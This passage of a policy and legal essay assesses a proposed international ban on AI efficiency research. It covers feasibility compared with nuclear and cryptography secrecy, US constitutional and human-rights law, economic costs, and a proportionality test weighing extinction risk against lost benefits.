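| AI efficiency research | About 5,000 at leading companies, 70,000 at top conferences | Few chips for small ideas, many for testing at scale | Very high | Low for small experiments | Not tried |

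The drafters' estimate of 5,000 technical staff is about ten times the number of Americans who had access to centrifuge secrets in 1966, and the conference figure is more than a hundred times that number. Secrecy is still possible with so many people, since over 500,000 Americans had held clearances for nuclear weapons information by then. But those people needed a clearance to get the information. A ban on AI research would have to cover scientists who already know how to do the work and have never agreed to keep it secret.

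AI research requires more equipment than cryptography but less than uranium enrichment. A cryptographer can make a discovery with a pencil, but testing a new training method takes at least a few chips. Barnett's estimates suggest that eight H100s are often enough. Methods that help only in very large training runs should be easier to contain.

AI methods are also easier to steal than centrifuge designs. Khan's organisation needed years and a network of suppliers to build centrifuges from blueprints, whereas someone who steals the code for a better training method can run it the same day on chips they already have.

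Commercial pressure against restrictions would probably be stronger than in any of the earlier cases. Encryption was only one part of many products, yet companies helped bring down the export controls on it within a few years of needing it for online trade. Better training methods matter to almost everything an AI company sells. The MIRI draft's technique whitelist, which had no equivalent in the export rules, could reduce this pressure by making an unapproved method worth much less to a company.

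Violations of restrictions on efficiency research would be easy to detect only at large companies. Three people working on gaming computers would be at least as hard to find as a hidden centrifuge plant. Gain-of-function research was easier to pause because the government that wanted to stop it also funded it. Governments don't have that control over AI companies, although they could get some by controlling access to chips.

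Together, these conditions are worse than those for centrifuges, where the agreement started with only a few governments and a small number of experts. Secrecy then delayed a determined country by perhaps two or three years. Expecting a ban on AI research to delay such a government for longer would be optimistic, though a ban could be much more effective against companies and scientists who want to stay within the law.

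The historical delays also date from a time when people had to rediscover each secret themselves. Union Carbide's 15 engineers took 15 months to master the centrifuge. A company could now give a similar problem to thousands of AI agents at once, so a ban that didn't control how people use existing models would probably cause a much shorter delay.

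## Judging whether a research ban is lawful and acceptable

The MIRI draft would have governments punish people for doing, funding, teaching or publishing certain AI research. Part of that ban would probably not survive a court challenge in the United States, one of the two countries the agreement depends on. Under American law, the government has wide freedom to stop funding research but very little power to stop people from publishing it. It is uncertain how far the government could stop them from doing the research.

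### Bans on publishing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop someone from publishing instead of imposing a penalty afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that using a classification system to block the release of AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. That conclusion is more credible because it doesn't help the MIRI draft, which Scher co-wrote. Neither the paper nor MIRI treats the matter as settled. MIRI's page for a later version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the work as a mentored project outside its team's expertise and a starting point for others.

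To justify a prior restraint, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Justice Potter Stewart used those words in 1971, when the Supreme Court let *The New York Times* go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government would struggle to show that a paper about a better optimizer would cause immediate damage. Someone would first have to read it, adopt the method, find enough chips and train a dangerous model, and the authorities could step in at any of these points.

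In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, even though nobody could have used it to build one without a large industry. But in that case the government could cite the known effects of an existing weapon. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

Classifying a paper wouldn't be enough to stop its publication either. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *Times* got them, and the newspaper was restrained from publishing them only after the government went to court. Officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial can reveal more secrets than the leak did.

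Courts are more lenient with a licensing system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and puts the burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher discuss these safeguards for the release of AI models, but a permit to publish research would need at least the same protection. Article VIII of the MIRI draft sets no deadline for decisions, gives researchers no appeal and doesn't require officials to prove anything, so an American law would have to add all three.

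The wording of Article VIII could also be too vague for a criminal law. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals court rejected a vagueness challenge to a state law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns (Krause, 2026). The court reasoned that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even when the answer is hard to establish. Whether a training method "dramatically" reduces compute becomes that kind of question only once someone sets a numerical threshold.

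### Bans on doing the research

A scientific paper is plainly speech, but software is harder to classify because it also makes a machine do something. In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case in the 1990s, the district court treated both his paper and his source code as speech, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Krause took a narrower view in 2026, holding that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Judges must look at who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. By that test, an optimizer could be speech when a researcher posts it for colleagues to study, but not when a data centre runs it.

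This may change, because Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the gun files, has asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). The Court has told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

Experiments are further from speech than code is, and whether the Constitution protects them at all is part of the open question in Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* The article notes that a city may limit the volume of all amplified outdoor music, but not of a single genre. A compute cap resembles the general limit because it applies to every training run, whatever its purpose, while a ban on efficiency research looks more like the limit on one genre.

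A content-neutral rule needs only a substantial relation to an important government interest, but if a rule singles out particular content, the government must show that its interest is compelling and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. Officials would say that a research ban singles out dangerous conduct, and judges have often accepted this argument in software cases. One judge upheld an indictment against an engineer for exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions. Scientists would reply that small training runs harm nobody and that the government objects only to what people might learn from them. That is a good argument, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

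Sunstein (2024) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI can raise serious free-speech issues when they affect human speakers or readers. A ban on human research would affect both. A rule that stopped only AI systems from designing their successors would probably be easier to defend, unless someone showed that it kept people from saying or reading something.

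The most helpful precedent for the draft's ban on assisting prohibited research is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law against giving terrorist groups material support, even when that support was training in peaceful conflict resolution, and didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. But the law didn't restrict what people said independently of those groups. By analogy, Congress could more easily forbid people from advising a secret superintelligence project than from teaching a university course on optimizers.

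### Funding, export rules and the treaty

The US government could refuse to fund efficiency research with few legal problems. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to subsidise some activities and not others. The government has less control over what grant-holders do outside the programme it funds. In 2013, the Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution. Congress could end federal grants for new training methods, but a university could challenge a law that punished it for privately funded research its staff published.

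Article VIII would also ban private funding of the research. Whether that part is lawful probably depends on whether the ban on the research itself is lawful, since a government can forbid people to finance a crime.

Existing export controls are a poor substitute for a ban. Under them, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export, which would matter in laboratories with many foreign staff. But the main regulations exclude published information, as well as the results of fundamental research if the scientists intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions on doing so. A university group could therefore publish a much better optimizer without a licence, while a company that kept the same method secret couldn't rely on either exclusion. Officials could narrow the exclusions, but they would then face the same free-speech objections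 they faced over encryption.

No agency could impose the ban unless Congress passed a new law. Mark and Scher cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance.

A treaty banning research would still have to comply with the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an agreement with Britain justify trying a civilian before a military court. It applied the same principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on certain hostile signs near embassies even though the government had a duty under international law to protect the dignity of foreign missions.

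Later changes by the treaty's officials would not automatically become American law either. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, were not law that US courts could enforce. Each time the Research Controls division redrew a category, Congress or an agency it had empowered would need to write the change into domestic rules. An American judge could also suspend part of the ban, and China would then have to decide whether to keep its own restrictions.

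### Human-rights law

International law protects the freedom to do research more directly than American law does. Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, states agree to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The UN committee that oversees the Covenant said in 2020 that this includes researchers' freedom to define their own aims and methods and to work with colleagues abroad. Article 15 also protects people who don't do research, by giving everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress.

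States may limit these rights by law for the general welfare. The committee supports precaution against serious and irreversible harm but warns that precaution shouldn't block beneficial science, so supporters and opponents of a ban could both cite the committee.

China ratified this Covenant in 2001, but the United States never has. The United States ratified the separate Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the sharing of information across borders, while China has only signed it. Researchers in either country would have little chance of using these treaties to overturn a ban.

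They would have a better chance in the European Union. Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and judges can apply this to EU institutions and to member states carrying out EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had breached Article 13 by imposing restrictions that pushed the Central European University to move teaching to Vienna.

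Despite the absolute wording of Article 13, Article 52 allows limits on the right if they have a basis in law, serve a genuine public interest, are proportionate and respect the essence of the right. A ban could be challenged even if it implemented an international agreement. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the Court of Justice annulled EU sanctions against a man on a UN Security Council list because the EU had violated his fundamental rights.

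| Ban on | US Constitution | Covenants and EU Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Presumed invalid unless the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable | Allowed only if lawful and necessary, for example for national security or public health |
| Public funding | Generally valid | No right to a particular grant |
| Doing the research | Unsettled, and stronger if it targets conduct instead of knowledge | Allowed only as a lawful and proportionate limit on scientific freedom |

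### What a ban would cost

The most predictable drawback of banning efficiency research is more expensive AI. If training became three times as efficient each year and chip prices stayed the same, a model that takes $270,000 worth of compute to train today would take $10,000 worth in three years. Under a fully effective ban, it would still take $270,000 worth.

Running finished models would also stay expensive. Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient chips, and Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban should also cover better algorithms for running models. If chips would otherwise do 1.3 times as much work per unit of electricity each year, then after ten years of a ban the same work would take almost 14 times as much electricity as it would have without one. But ending the largest training runs would save some electricity.

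The losses to medicine are harder to estimate. The draft exempts research on particular applications, but scientists also use general-purpose models, which the ban would hold back. The loss might be smaller than enthusiasts fear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through years of clinical trials. Unless governments reform the trials, better models will bring cures only a little sooner. Kapoor and his co-authors want that reform, so they would measure the loss from a ban by the benefits people could have had with better institutions.

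Any harm to safety research would prolong the ban and so increase all its other burdens. If alignment research went half as fast, work that needed ten years would take twenty, and everyone would bear those burdens for twice as long.

Researchers would lose the most. Some of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading companies could move to permitted applications, but a doctoral student who had spent four years on training methods could no longer legally work in that specialism. American and Chinese officials would interview former researchers, and governments would track their jobs. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would let researchers refuse to give answers that might help convict them. This protection is important, but it would make the interviews less useful.

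Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense. Because penalties could be this severe, it would matter a great deal who decided which research was illegal. Under the draft, officials in Research Controls would decide, and they could use that power to hold back a foreign rival or protect a company at home.

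### The case for accepting the costs

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They acknowledge that the drawbacks of their proposed agreement are lost benefits, some risk of authoritarianism, the end of the US lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information and losses for industry, but they argue that the alternative is worse.

Supporters of a ban start from a risk of extinction that many experts put at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI outperformed people at every task. Governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. No regulator would license a reactor with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth, however much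 its designers had invested in their careers.

The drafters also compare the risks to liberty with and without an agreement. Without one, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. An agency that monitors AI researchers could abuse its powers, but courts and voters might still be able to restrain it, whereas they might be unable to restrain whoever controlled a superintelligence.

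A mistaken ban is also easier to correct than a mistaken failure to act. Governments can lift an unnecessary ban after losing some years of progress, but if the drafters are right about the danger and governments do nothing, there may be nobody left to change the policy. This is the best argument for a ban, but it depends on the ban working. If a ban delayed a determined government by only two or three years, people would live with most of its drawbacks and still face much of the risk.

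### The case for resilience and open research

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They think some of the AI industry's strongest critics, like its chief executives, wrongly assume that capability alone will determine what happens to society. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, and into reforming institutions. Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet.

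They acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their argument doesn't rule out every restriction. But it suggests that a government should consider what else it could do with the money and political support a research ban would use up. Unlike a ban, which helps only while it holds, better defences against cyberattacks would help even if a secret project succeeded.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have better AI before the defenders are ready. The reply is convincing for some threats, but it doesn't show that banning efficiency research is the best way to give defenders more time.

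Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI systems can yet carry out open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team sees a growing gap between open-ended research and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. This is only modestly reassuring about efficiency research, because anyone with enough chips can check a new training method fairly easily by counting the operations and measuring the loss.

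Civil libertarians object to giving the government this power at all. Barthold, quoted in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their political opponents deciding what AI may say. The same concern applies to research, because a government that distrusted a university could find that the university's work "materially" advanced superintelligence, and few outsiders would know enough to disagree.

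Mark and Scher quote Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article, objecting in 2005 that the secrecy rules behind that case cover the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture. He argued that the rules therefore denied free speech on the only public policy that had ever put the nation's survival at risk. A ban on publishing AI research could create the same problem, because citizens would have to judge the danger without seeing the best evidence for it.

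### A proportionality test

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere often resolve such conflicts by asking in turn whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The answers depend heavily on how much a government tries to ban.

Suppose a narrow law let a judge delay publication of a new method for one year if it cut training compute at least tenfold. Both this law and the full MIRI ban would pass the first step, because preventing mass death is a legitimate aim. The government would need to show that the danger was real, but not exactly how large it was. It would have a weaker case if its main aim were to protect its companies' lead. Mark and Scher mention national competitiveness as another benefit of classifying research, and a court might consider that a poor reason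 to silence scientists.

The second step, suitability, depends on evidence about how well each law would work. The narrow law would slow the spread of a method, but the method's inventors could still use it in every training run below the cap. The full ban would also forbid the research and keep unapproved methods out of monitored runs. It would probably restrain large companies well but do little to restrain small groups or secretive governments. Both laws could still meet the suitability requirement, because a measure usually only has to contribute to its aim, not achieve it completely.

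The full ban would be harder to defend on necessity. Its defenders would have to show that lowering the cap or limiting research compute wouldn't work nearly as well. They have a reasonable argument about discoveries that need little compute, since a limit on research compute would miss them. They would find it much harder to justify banning courses on methods that are already in textbooks, or prohibiting work that inspectors could safely supervise. The narrow law is easier to defend as necessary, though a judge might ask whether scientists would agree to a voluntary delay. This step also depends on how effective the ban would be, but compared with the alternatives.

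Only the final balance depends mainly on the size of the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better general-purpose models would save a million lives a year and that the full ban would prevent this for 20 years. The ban would cost 20 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by

20 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

to save as many lives as it cost. If the risk is 10 percent, the ban has to remove about a fortieth of it. If the risk is 0.1 percent, even a perfect ban would cost more lives than it could be expected to save. Counting future generations would favour the ban, and counting lost freedom would favour its opponents.

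On these figures, even someone who believes in a 10 percent risk should reject the full ban if it would remove only a hundredth of that risk. The narrow law would need to remove much less risk to be justified, because it would delay only a few papers. An EU court might also reject the full ban without weighing lives, if it decided that closing a whole field for decades destroyed the essence of scientific freedom.

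American judges don't apply this test to prior restraints. The narrow law would do less damage to science than the full ban, but it would restrict publication, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Congress might find it easier to defend a law against running the experiments, even though that law would be much more intrusive.
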